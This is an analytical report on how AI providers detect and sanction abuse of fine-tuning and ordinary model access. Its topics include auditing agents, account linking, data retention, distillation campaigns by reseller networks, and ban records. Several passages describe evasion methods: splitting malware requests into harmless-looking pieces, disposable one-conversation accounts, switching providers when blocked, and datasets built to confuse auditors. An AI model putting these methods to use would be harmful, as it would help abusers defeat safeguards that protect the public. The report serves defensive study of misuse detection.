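The documented signals of fine-tuning abuse all concern a whole job. OpenAI rejects files with "too many" violating examples, so it must count them across the file, and both OpenAI and Microsoft test finished models. Published cases of detection beyond the single job involve ordinary model use rather than fine-tuning. For example, Anthropic reported shared payment methods and synchronized traffic in the distillation campaigns of 2026. Providers may well monitor fine-tuning customers in the same ways without announcing it, since one account and one payment record usually cover both services.

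A running count of rejected uploads would be a useful signal of fine-tuning abuse, since abusers can otherwise keep retrying without penalty. The count would also flag honest customers such as Ayala, whose organization needed violent text for a classifier, so a reviewer would have to look at what changed between uploads. An honest customer will often remove the flagged material or ask support for help, while an abuser has to keep whatever makes the data harmful.

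There is some evidence from ordinary use that reviewing each step separately works badly. *Magnet* (2026), a research proposal for tracking misuse across sessions, cites a test of coding agents, which are AI systems that write software with little supervision. The testers spread a security flaw over a series of requests that each looked harmless. The agents wrote exploitable code in 53% to 86% of cases, and AI reviewers approved about a quarter of the flawed changes.

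### An auditing agent for whole jobs

In October 2025, Egler and colleagues tested an agent that audits whole fine-tuning jobs. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could read training examples one at a time or have another model summarize the whole file. It could also question the original and fine-tuned models, run code, test a model with 330 standard harmful requests, and rewrite those requests to fit what it had noticed in the data.

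The rewriting matters because a harmful model may behave well until someone asks in the right way. The agent could read the training data, form a theory of what the customer wanted to teach the model, and test that theory on the finished model. With only the standard requests, it caught 19.4% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate. It caught 23.1% with only the training data and 56.2% with all its tools.

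The eight harmful jobs covered six kinds of attack, all taken from earlier research. The five harmless ones included deliberately difficult cases, such as text in Kashmiri and insecure code written for teaching. Egler and colleagues audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, so the 56.2% is a share of 160 audits of only eight models. The agent caught each harmful model at least once, but caught some much more reliably than others. It did worst on a dataset whose examples contained no hint of their purpose.

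Some of the false alarms had a real basis. The Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully or coherently. The agent also gave high risk scores to a model trained on data about proteins and disease, because it classified the data as false medical information. In cases like the Kashmiri one, a provider might be right to hold back the model but wrong to treat the customer as an abuser.

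The headline figure is fragile. When the agent had every tool except the ability to run code, its detection rate at 1% false positives was 4.2%. At 5% false positives, the two versions were almost equal, at 59.5% and 60.1%. A 1% rate here means about one false alarm, so one or two extra high scores could explain the difference at 1%. The results at 5% are probably more reliable.

Egler and colleagues improved detection by having ten agents audit the same job and giving their reports to another agent, which investigated further and set the final score. When the agents could only inspect the training data and question the two models, this method caught 49.4% of harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. If that result also rests on 100 audits of harmless models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3%.

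A basic audit took several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning jobs in the study cost $120 on average. But for a twenty-cent job like Qi and colleagues', the audit would cost five times as much as the training, and the ten-agent version at least 50 times as much. Skipping such small jobs to save money would let attacks like theirs through.

Egler and colleagues present the agent as a starting point that needs more work before providers can use it. They also expect abusers to design datasets that confuse or distract it, although their own attempts to distract it failed.

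### What a 1% false positive rate means for 100,000 jobs

Malicious jobs are probably rare, which makes even a fairly accurate detector hard to use. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of a provider's 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. A detector with the study's detection rate would flag about 28 of them, along with 1% of the 99,950 honest jobs, or about 1,000. Only about one flagged job in 37 would be malicious.

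If the provider suspended every flagged customer, and each had ordered one job, it would suspend about 36 honest customers for every abuser it caught, and it would miss 22 of the malicious jobs. The real numbers could be better, because the study used difficult cases of both honest and malicious jobs. A detector might wrongly flag fewer simple jobs, such as training a model to sort email, and it might catch clumsy attacks more often.

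People could review the flagged jobs. At OpenAI's early pace of about 800 models a day, 100,000 jobs take about four months, so a thousand false alarms would come to about eight a day, which a small team could handle.

A second signal can reduce the number much further. Suppose that half of malicious customers, but only 1% of honest ones, share a payment card with an account the provider has already banned. These rates are also made up for the example. If the provider picks out only the jobs that set off both signals, the numbers change as follows:

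| | Malicious jobs | Honest jobs | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 50 | 99,950 | 0.05% |
| Flagged by the audit | 28 | 1,000 | 2.7% |
| Flagged by the audit and the shared card | 14 | 10 | 58% |

In terms of odds, the calculation starts with 1,999 honest jobs for each malicious one. An audit flag is 56.2 times as common among malicious jobs as among honest ones, so flagged jobs include about 36 honest ones for each malicious one. The shared card is 50 times as common among malicious customers, which lowers that number to about 0.7.

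This only works if the two signals are independent, meaning that an honest job flagged by the audit is no more likely than any other honest job to set off the second signal. Two checks of the same data will often wrongly flag the same job. A security company training a malware detector on malicious code, for example, could easily fail both. If half of the 1,000 wrongly flagged jobs also failed the second check, 500 honest jobs would remain alongside 14 malicious ones. The malicious share would still be 2.7%, and the second check would have missed half of the malicious jobs.

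*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) proposes a possible second signal, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as it processes text to estimate the probability that the text is harmful. A provider could reject datasets that score above one threshold and review those that score in a range below it. The classifier uses different evidence from an agent that reads the text, but both judge the same dataset. Payment records are more likely to be independent because they don't depend on the dataset's contents.

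Requiring both signals misses 36 of the 50 malicious jobs. A provider could review the 24 jobs that triggered both signals first, then review the rest.

An account's earlier audits can also help detect abuse. If each audit had an independent 56.2% chance of catching a harmful job, an abuser who submitted three would have an 82% chance of getting at least one through, but a 92% chance of setting off at least one alarm. A provider that reviewed the whole account after the first alarm could then find the jobs it had missed. This review should come before any suspension, because at a 1% false positive rate an honest customer with 100 jobs would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

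### ScopeCreep and the one-conversation account

Account history helps only if an abuser keeps using the same account. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses. The operator used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to a piece of Windows malware, then abandoned the account and opened another. The case involved ordinary use of ChatGPT, not fine-tuning.

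In one conversation, the operator asked for help with a faulty web request, which is a common programming question. Each new account reset any count of past violations and had no earlier behavior to compare with. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges the same weakness in its proposed defense, which tracks a user across sessions and therefore needs a stable identifier such as an account. The paper suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to get.

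Changing accounts did not hide the operator from OpenAI, which banned all the accounts. OpenAI also worked with a code-hosting site to take down the malware, which the operator had disguised as an add-on for video games. OpenAI credits its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" but doesn't explain how the process connected the accounts. The case can't show how often changing accounts works, because OpenAI's reports include only operators it caught.

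The same tactic would be less convenient for fine-tuning. ScopeCreep's operator could copy the improved code and leave, while a customer who trains a harmful model on a hosted service needs the account, or at least a working key, for as long as they want to use the model. This gives the provider more time to find the model, though the customer may need only a few answers from it.

### How investigators connect accounts

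OpenAI's other case reports give a better idea of how linking works, though all of them concern ordinary use rather than fine-tuning. In *Cyber Operation* (2025), published that October, OpenAI linked a small number of accounts to one Russian-speaking operator, who worked on the same code across conversations. As further evidence, OpenAI saw the people behind the accounts post signs of their activity in a Telegram channel used by criminal groups.

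In fine-tuning, matching training data could serve the same purpose as the shared code. A match on public data would be weak evidence of a connection, because many honest customers train on the same public datasets and safety researchers reuse published collections of harmful requests. Two accounts that upload the same unpublished dataset are much more likely to be connected, although they could belong to colleagues at one company.

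Timing and language are weaker signals. In February 2025, OpenAI described a group of accounts, which it called "Peer Review", that wrote in Chinese and were active during business hours in mainland China, a description that would fit hundreds of millions of people. The accounts' work was more distinctive, since several were used for tasks related to a tool for monitoring protests abroad on social media. OpenAI also believed that several people may have used one of the accounts. One account can therefore have several users, just as one person can have several accounts.

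Other companies can supply signals that a provider could not get from its own logs. OpenAI banned one group of accounts after Meta sent it a lead about a possible online scam in Cambodia. OpenAI also shared its findings on a romance scam with other companies, and Meta traced the activity to a newly established scam compound in Cambodia. An outside tip is also more likely to be independent of the provider's own classifiers, which makes it valuable for the reasons in the base-rate example.

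OpenAI's reports on ScopeCreep, Peer Review and the October case do not mention shared payment cards or devices. OpenAI may use these signals and prefer not to reveal them, since a published signal is easier to avoid. Identity documents could also help, but they are not conclusive. In a job scam that OpenAI tentatively linked to North Korea, operators tried to recruit people to lend their identities so that fake applicants could pass background checks.

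Linking accounts can also wrongly group separate people who behave alike. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that similar accounts may belong to people working together or to independent users, and that stronger identity checks reduce this uncertainty but also reduce access and privacy.

### How long the evidence lasts

An investigator can compare accounts only while the provider still has their records. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which can include requests, answers and the results of automated classifiers, for no more than 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. If two accounts were active more than a month apart and nothing was flagged at the time, OpenAI may have deleted the first account's text before anyone could compare it with the second's.

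Fine-tuning can leave evidence for longer, because OpenAI keeps training files and job records until the customer deletes them. Azure OpenAI customers can likewise delete their training data at any time, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*. If an abuser deletes the file but keeps the model, the provider can still test the model but loses much of the useful evidence. When Egler and colleagues' agent could query the two models but not see the training data, it detected only 1.4% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate.

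A provider could save a fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for every file it rejects. It could then recognize the same file on another account without storing the data. A simple fingerprint would match only exact copies. To find similar files, the provider would have to keep more information about what customers had uploaded.

Some large customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider discards requests and answers after processing them. These agreements are common in banking, healthcare and law, where companies have their own confidentiality duties. OpenAI offers them only to customers it has approved. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's checks for these customers originally judged each interaction separately, so they could miss patterns that appear only across several interactions.

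OpenAI's zero-retention option covers ordinary requests but not fine-tuning jobs or uploaded files, so OpenAI might have a customer's training file but no record of what the customer later asked the model. Zero retention applies to the content of requests and answers, so a provider can still compare sign-up details, payments and times of use. OpenAI can withdraw the option from a specific customer for certain models to investigate or prevent severe risks. It then keeps content that its classifiers flag, which its staff may read. But it has to notify the customer in writing first, which could warn a suspect.

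Anthropic took a stricter approach for its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes Claude Fable 5. Since June 9, 2026, it has required 30 days' data retention for these models, even for organizations that otherwise have zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Staff can read conversations only through a controlled process that records each access.

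The 30-day rule also applies to these models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company holds the data. An operator with one account at Amazon and another at Google would therefore leave evidence in two places, and the companies would have to share information to link the accounts.

Anthropic expected customers to dislike the policy. In an August 2026 risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it said the change posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI, its main competitor, chose a different method.

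### Monitoring data that the provider does not hold

OpenAI announced that method, Private Safety Processing, on August 19, 2026. For customers with zero retention, requests and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's automated systems analyze related interactions there and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. As an example of the kind of pattern the method looks for, an OpenAI manager told Axios that someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

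Anthropic introduced a similar system two weeks later. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says effective detection requires storing data long enough to compare it "across time and accounts". Some of the misuse Anthropic had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. Stolen credentials are hard to spot without monitoring traffic for unusual behavior. The system looks for signs of them and for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Some customers had zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 while they waited for the system.

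Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that Anthropic's monitoring system entered public beta in November. When the system finds a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" without the conversation text for the customer's security team. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring itself.

The systems differ in who acts on an alert. OpenAI receives a limited signal that it can use to decide on enforcement, and customers can choose to share the underlying conversations if they want to appeal. Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer, whose staff then handle them. This suits a bank whose key has been stolen or whose employee is misusing the model. It would do little good if the people running the account were the abusers, so it depends heavily on Anthropic's choice of customers.

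Keeping each customer's data in separate storage may also make it harder to link accounts at different companies. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether its system can compare one customer's traffic with another's. OpenAI mentions bad actors who coordinate across accounts as a reason for its system, but doesn't explain in its announcement how the system would link accounts at unrelated customers.

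Both systems were built for ordinary use. OpenAI's documentation lists fine-tuning jobs as ineligible for zero retention and for the version of Private Safety Processing in which OpenAI stores the encrypted content. Keeping training files raises its own privacy problem, because a customer's fine-tuning file may contain private emails or confidential business records, and the provider may keep it for much longer than 30 days. Ansari notes that monitoring every query affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs, but that comparison concerns the large runs developers use to build their models.

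## Networks of fraudulent accounts and resold access, 2026

The largest published cases of account linking involve companies trying to copy a model rather than customers trying to retrain it. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used Claude's answers to improve their own models.

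The accounts distilled Claude by sending it ordinary requests, and did not use a fine-tuning service. The case still helps in judging controls on fine-tuning customers, because it shows how many accounts a determined operator can get and how quickly it can replace them.

### What Anthropic reported in February

The three campaigns differed greatly in size, and Anthropic had different evidence for each:

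| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it wanted | Evidence specific to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Timing matched its public product plans |

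Individual requests looked harmless. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because tens of thousands of variations on such prompts arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers against set criteria. Such grades can be used to train a model, as a grader's scores are in reinforcement fine-tuning.

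Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. The resellers spread requests over many accounts, on Anthropic's own API and on cloud platforms, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

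Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in naming the three companies. It relied on network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic also detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. These details are specific enough to be persuasive, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

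None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, covered the accusations. It quotes two skeptics. Erik Cambria, an AI professor in Singapore, said that the line between legitimate use and exploitation is often blurry, since US companies use distillation too. His point is about when distillation is acceptable, and would not excuse opening accounts under false identities. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, suggested that Anthropic may have wanted to build a case against selling more chips to China. Anthropic made that case openly in the same post as its accusations, but a political motive doesn't make its account data wrong.

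Anthropic had little chance of redress in court. The US Copyright Office holds that copyright requires a human author and that writing a prompt is not enough, so an AI company probably doesn't own its model's answers. The remaining option was the contract, which is hard to enforce against customers who signed up under false names, so in practice Anthropic had to rely on controlling accounts.

Anthropic built classifiers to detect distillation patterns and tools to find coordinated accounts, and began developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. A fake startup's account can be worth much more than an ordinary one. According to Okta, which sells login and identity software, Anthropic gives startups it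 accepts $25,000 to $100,000 in free credits.

### The market behind the accounts

Most people who buy resold access are not training a rival model. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a market that includes students, professors, hobbyists and ordinary software developers. Resellers, known in China as "transfer stations", advertise openly and charge 70% to 90% less than the official price. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House, which issued a memo on distillation in April 2026, both misread this market as one that a few laboratories designed to copy models. If Qian is right, a reseller's account has almost certainly broken the provider's rules but is weak evidence of distillation.

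Few resellers run the whole business themselves. Some suppliers open accounts in bulk, others provide phone numbers for sign-up checks, and others study Anthropic's software to see when its checks change. The reseller buys accounts from these suppliers and forwards customers' requests. When a provider shuts down one reseller, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

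The low prices come partly from free credits for new accounts, educational discounts and $200 subscriptions shared among several people. Some resellers use stolen payment cards. Willison (2026), summarizing an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds that some resellers route requests through other companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots.

Okta found a small reseller, Poison Claude, which had 881 users and explained its method on its website. It pooled accounts that came with free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gave new cloud customers, and charged 5% to 15% of the official price. A $100 credit therefore sells for $5 to $15, and the business makes money only if each new account costs less than that. An identity check that added $50 to the cost of each account would make it unprofitable.

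Some resellers also cheat their customers by substituting a cheaper model for the one they advertise. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited 28 endpoints on six resale platforms (an endpoint is the address to which customers send requests for a particular model). Seven endpoints gave answers statistically inconsistent with the advertised model.

The audit uses obscure questions with numerical answers. Fang and colleagues first ask the genuine model each question several times and keep only those it answers consistently, even if it is consistently wrong. They then ask the reseller the same questions and count how often the answers differ. In one test, four genuine models repeated their recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time. In controlled trials, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have made sense for a reseller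 and flagged none of the 16 genuine endpoints.

The audit's threshold should wrongly flag no more than about 5% of honest endpoints, or one or two out of 28, so most of the seven flagged endpoints were probably not serving the advertised model faithfully. Most of the seven advertised expensive proprietary models, where a reseller saves the most by substituting a cheaper one. But six platforms are too few to show how common the practice is across the market. Qian reports a similar result from researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, who audited 17 resellers. Resold access to "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for Google's official service.

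Model substitution also makes bans less effective. A reseller that loses its Claude accounts can send requests to another model until it has new accounts, and many customers may not notice.

Neither Qian nor Okta describes a reseller that offers fine-tuning jobs. Resellers stay in business by moving customers between interchangeable accounts, which works poorly for fine-tuning because a tuned model exists only in the account used to train it.

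### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

The countermeasures of February 2026 did not stop large-scale distillation. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described much larger campaigns, again through ordinary use of Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one pool, plus a second pool |
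| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one 10-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

Alibaba's campaign was more than nine times as large as the three February campaigns combined. In two weeks, DeepSeek had about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Anthropic can count only what it detects, so better detection may explain part of the increase.

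When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same resellers.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and used saved exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Such requests are probably harder to recognize as distillation because real people wrote them for their own purposes. The practice also exposed the customers' data, including surveillance records and working passwords, to a company they didn't know they were dealing with.

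Some companies did not need accounts. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used transcripts bought from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. In May, Qian had called the systematic sale of such records unverified. Bans can raise the price of new transcripts but can't recover those already sold. Anthropic also concluded that MiniMax had set up its own reseller through a shell company to collect training data.

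By September, Anthropic was trying to trace groups of reseller accounts to an organization and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one by one. It could also require suspected resellers to verify their identity, and it banned accounts that failed to do so. Other measures made stolen transcripts less useful for training. For example, Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text.

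Two days before Anthropic's September report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, had accused six companies of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It named StepFun as well as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Z.ai, and said the campaigns had targeted versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. OpenAI and Google had both reported attempts to copy their models in February.

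The agencies advised AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers can spoil a competitor's training data without alerting the competitor the way a ban would. But an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, and so would have little chance to appeal.

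Resold access can also help criminals hide. Qian points out that when a request comes through a reseller, the provider sees the reseller's network address, not the customer's. Okta adds that a sophisticated reseller's customers may be able to evade detection. Both describe ordinary model use, not fine-tuning.

### Sharing account data between companies

A distiller banned by one provider can turn to another. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up because of the model's safeguards. It then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees considered weaker. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. The agencies therefore recommend comparing activity across AI companies, cloud platforms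 and services that combine many models.

Anthropic has shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities since at least February. In its February post, it did not say what the indicators contained, or whether they included customers' names or payment details. Other companies have also shared observations that helped Anthropic attribute some of the February campaigns. Sharing indicators should be especially useful against resellers, because finding one shared pool of accounts can expose several companies' campaigns.

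The same approach could help with fine-tuning. A customer whose harmful dataset fails one provider's checks can submit it to another. If providers exchanged fingerprints of rejected files, the second provider could recognize an exact copy.

When companies share warnings about accounts, a false positive at one could lead several to cut off an honest customer. Resellers sometimes use stolen keys, so a warning that names the account holder could lead companies to suspend the victim of the theft. Providers could reduce these risks by sharing details that point to the operator, such as a network address or payment card used to set up many accounts, and by each investigating before suspending anyone.

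### What it costs to replace banned accounts

The daily cost of replacing banned accounts is the number of accounts held, times the share banned each day, times the price of a new one. In February, Anthropic reported a network of 20,000 accounts. If the provider banned a hypothetical 5% of a network that size each day, the operator would have to replace 1,000 accounts daily.

A reliable market price for a new Claude account is hard to find, but related prices give a rough guide. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* found TikTok accounts on sale for about $3.20 each. Okta found a seller asking $40 for an account at an AI video service, but the offer was a scam. The Russian middlemen described earlier charged about $50 to get a Claude account through identity verification.

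| Price of a new account | Cost per day | Cost per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| $3.20 | $3,200 | $96,000 |
| $40 | $40,000 | $1.2 million |
| $50 | $50,000 | $1.5 million |

These totals leave out the cost of using the model, any credit lost when an account is banned, and the work of keeping the network running. They also assume that the supply of accounts never runs out.

The cost of bans to a distiller depends on how many exchanges it gets from each account. At its peak, Alibaba conducted nearly 3 million exchanges a day through just over 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. If each account cost $50 and 5% were banned each day, replacing them would add about 0.3 cents to the cost of each exchange, which a large company could easily afford.

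Bans would be much more expensive for a distiller that used each account less. If Moonshot spread its 300,000 forwarded requests evenly over its 5,380 accounts, each account sent about six a day. At that volume, the same ban rate and account price would add about 45 cents to each exchange. A distiller can make its accounts look more ordinary by using them less, but it then needs many more of them. Identity verification strengthens this effect by raising the price of every account, so it complements limits on volume well.

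### When one job is enough

This arithmetic doesn't carry over directly to fine-tuning abuse. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains that a copied model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller can obtain. Each ban interrupts the supply of outputs or makes it more expensive, even if the provider never catches every account.

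Someone who wants a harmful model may need only one successful fine-tuning job. If a provider bans 5% of abusive accounts a day, an account lasts 20 days on average, which is long enough to train the model and ask it thousands of questions. That ban rate would cost a 20,000-account network up to $1.5 million a month, but it might cost this person nothing, because they may never need a second account.

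Fine-tuning abuse from one account with a ten-example training file also lacks the massive traffic, thousands of repetitive prompts and coordinated accounts that expose distillation.

The provider can do more by catching the job before the customer can use the model. Suppose that it bans the account whenever it catches a harmful job, that each new attempt has the same chance of being caught, and that the abuser keeps trying until one job gets through. The average number of accounts needed is then 1 divided by the share of jobs that the checks miss:

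| Share of harmful jobs caught before use | Accounts needed on average | Cost at $3.20 each | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.2% | 2.3 | $7 | $114 |
| 90% | 10 | $32 | $500 |
| 99% | 100 | $320 | $5,000 |

The first row uses the detection rate of Egler and colleagues' best auditing agent, and the other two are hypothetical. Raising the price of an account from $3.20 to $50 makes a successful attack about 16 times as expensive at any detection rate. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% makes it 10 times as expensive. The effects of identity checks and better screening therefore multiply, but if screening is weak, the attack is cheap even at $50 per account.

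Real attempts would not be independent. An abuser can learn from each rejection and change the data, which lowers the cost, but a provider that recognizes the file or the person from an earlier attempt can reject the next one immediately.

A provider can reasonably watch a distillation network for a few days to find out who is behind it, since a few thousand more exchanges add little to a campaign of millions. But it should disable a harmful fine-tuned model before investigating, because a few answers may be all the customer needs.

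## The public record of suspensions and appeals, 2023 to 2026

Disabling a harmful model is one of several sanctions a provider can choose from. Some apply to a single fine-tuning job and others to the customer. Roughly from mildest to most severe, they are:

| Sanction | What it stops | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected dataset | Training on that file | The account, the data and the chance to try again |
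| Blocked model | Use of the finished model | The account and the data |
| Warning | Nothing directly | Everything |
| Lost feature | Use of one model or service | The rest of the account |
| Suspended account | All further use, including of tuned models on the provider's servers | Answers already received and any downloaded weights |
| Lawsuit | Whatever the court orders the customer to stop | Copies nobody can trace |

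If a provider rejects the dataset, no training takes place, so there is nothing to undo. The customer can still change the file or take it to another provider.

Blocking a finished model can cost an honest customer the money spent on training. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, an OpenAI customer complained of spending $500 on a job that OpenAI then flagged for "harassment". The customer said the data taught the model a specialized computer language and contained no negative words. The customer had ignored earlier false alarms because those jobs cost about $5, and an abuser whose job cost twenty cents would lose even less.

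OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a chance to adjust before OpenAI restricts or closes the account. Common reasons include trying to get around safety filters, misusing API keys and abnormal patterns of use. A warning doesn't reverse what the customer has already done, but it may lead someone who broke a rule by accident to stop. It may also prompt someone with a harmful model to collect its answers quickly before losing access.

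OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains how a customer can lose ordinary use of GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organization repeatedly reaches the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organization loses access to GPT-5. The process currently focuses on suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. A seven-day deadline would be far too slow for fine-tuning abuse, since a small job can finish in 15 minutes.

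OpenAI can also block one person without cutting off the business whose product they use, if the business sends a stable code for each user. OpenAI can't currently unblock a code, so an honest user blocked by mistake stays blocked. Abusers can evade a block by opening a new account with the business and getting a new code, so OpenAI asks businesses to prevent this.

### What suspension can't recall

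Suspending a customer cuts off their access to a tuned model kept on the provider's servers, but Tinker customers can download theirs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* describes how a customer exports the weights and receives a temporary download link for each file. The links expire, but the downloaded files keep working on any suitable machine. Customers can also publish a saved model so that other Tinker users can load it. If the company suspended the person who trained a harmful model, it would also need to withdraw any published version and check whether anyone else had built on it.

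Customers can set a saved model to delete itself after a chosen time. This reduces storage costs, but it could remove evidence before an investigator looks for it.

The downloads add less risk than they would for a model available only through its provider, because abusers can already fine-tune open weights elsewhere. Tinker mainly saves them from having to arrange the hardware.

A lawsuit can act against people whom a suspension can't affect, as in Microsoft's case against Storm-2139. A court might also order a former customer to delete downloaded weights, but it could not easily find copies the customer had already shared anonymously.

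### The search for a ban over fine-tuning

Searches found no public case of OpenAI banning an account specifically for harmful fine-tuning. One could still be reported in a less prominent document or in Anthropic's, Google's or Microsoft's threat reports.

The best-known suspension involving model training is ByteDance's, in December 2023. The Verge's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's account* reported that ByteDance had used text generated by GPT models to train a competing model in China, in violation of OpenAI's and Microsoft's developer terms. After the original report appeared, OpenAI confirmed it had suspended the account while it investigated. It called ByteDance's use of its API "minimal" and said it would ask for changes or terminate the account if it found a violation.

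OpenAI's suspension did not affect most of ByteDance's GPT use, which went through Microsoft's Azure platform. The Verge asked Microsoft whether it would also suspend ByteDance but reported no answer. ByteDance was training its own model on GPT outputs, not using OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

OpenAI's threat reports contain many more bans. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, or about two a month. Each network can include many accounts. The table gives a selection of documented suspensions, including one that came to light through a lawsuit:

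| Made public | Account holder | Ground | Use of hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | ByteDance | Suspected training of a rival model on GPT outputs | None reported |
| October 2025 | Korean-speaking operators | Developing malware and phishing messages | None reported |
| October 2025 | Chinese-speaking operators | Phishing and malware, with targets including Taiwan's chip industry | None reported |
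| February 2026 | "Date Bait", a network probably in Cambodia | Romance scam aimed at Indonesian men | None reported |
| February 2026 | "False Witness", also probably in Cambodia | Posing as lawyers and US law enforcement | None reported |
| April 2026 | A man accused of stalking | Alleged harassment of a former girlfriend | None reported |

Date Bait is the closest case to one involving a customer who might fine-tune a model, because OpenAI banned an API customer along with a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. The scammers used the API to automate conversations with their targets. Their ads led to a chatbot instructed to act as a flirtatious receptionist, and people later took over to demand money. Instructions seem to have been enough, so the scammers had little need to train a model.

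The malware cases are more surprising. OpenAI's models refused openly malicious requests, so the operators asked for harmless-looking pieces of code that they could combine elsewhere. Fine-tuning might have removed those refusals, but the operators may have found this approach easier, or they may have used other models for the requests that ChatGPT refused.

Some of the evidence behind these bans would work equally well against fine-tuning customers. In the Chinese-language case, someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from an email address also used to register a ChatGPT account. A provider could match a fine-tuning customer's email address in the same way without looking at their training data.

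The reports also show that a ban may do little to stop an operator. The October 2025 report describes the return of "Stop News", an influence operation, probably from Russia, that OpenAI had disrupted before. OpenAI stopped another campaign, "A2Z", in 2024, and its operator had links to an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. ScopeCreep's operator switched to a new account after every conversation.

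### What the missing cases can show

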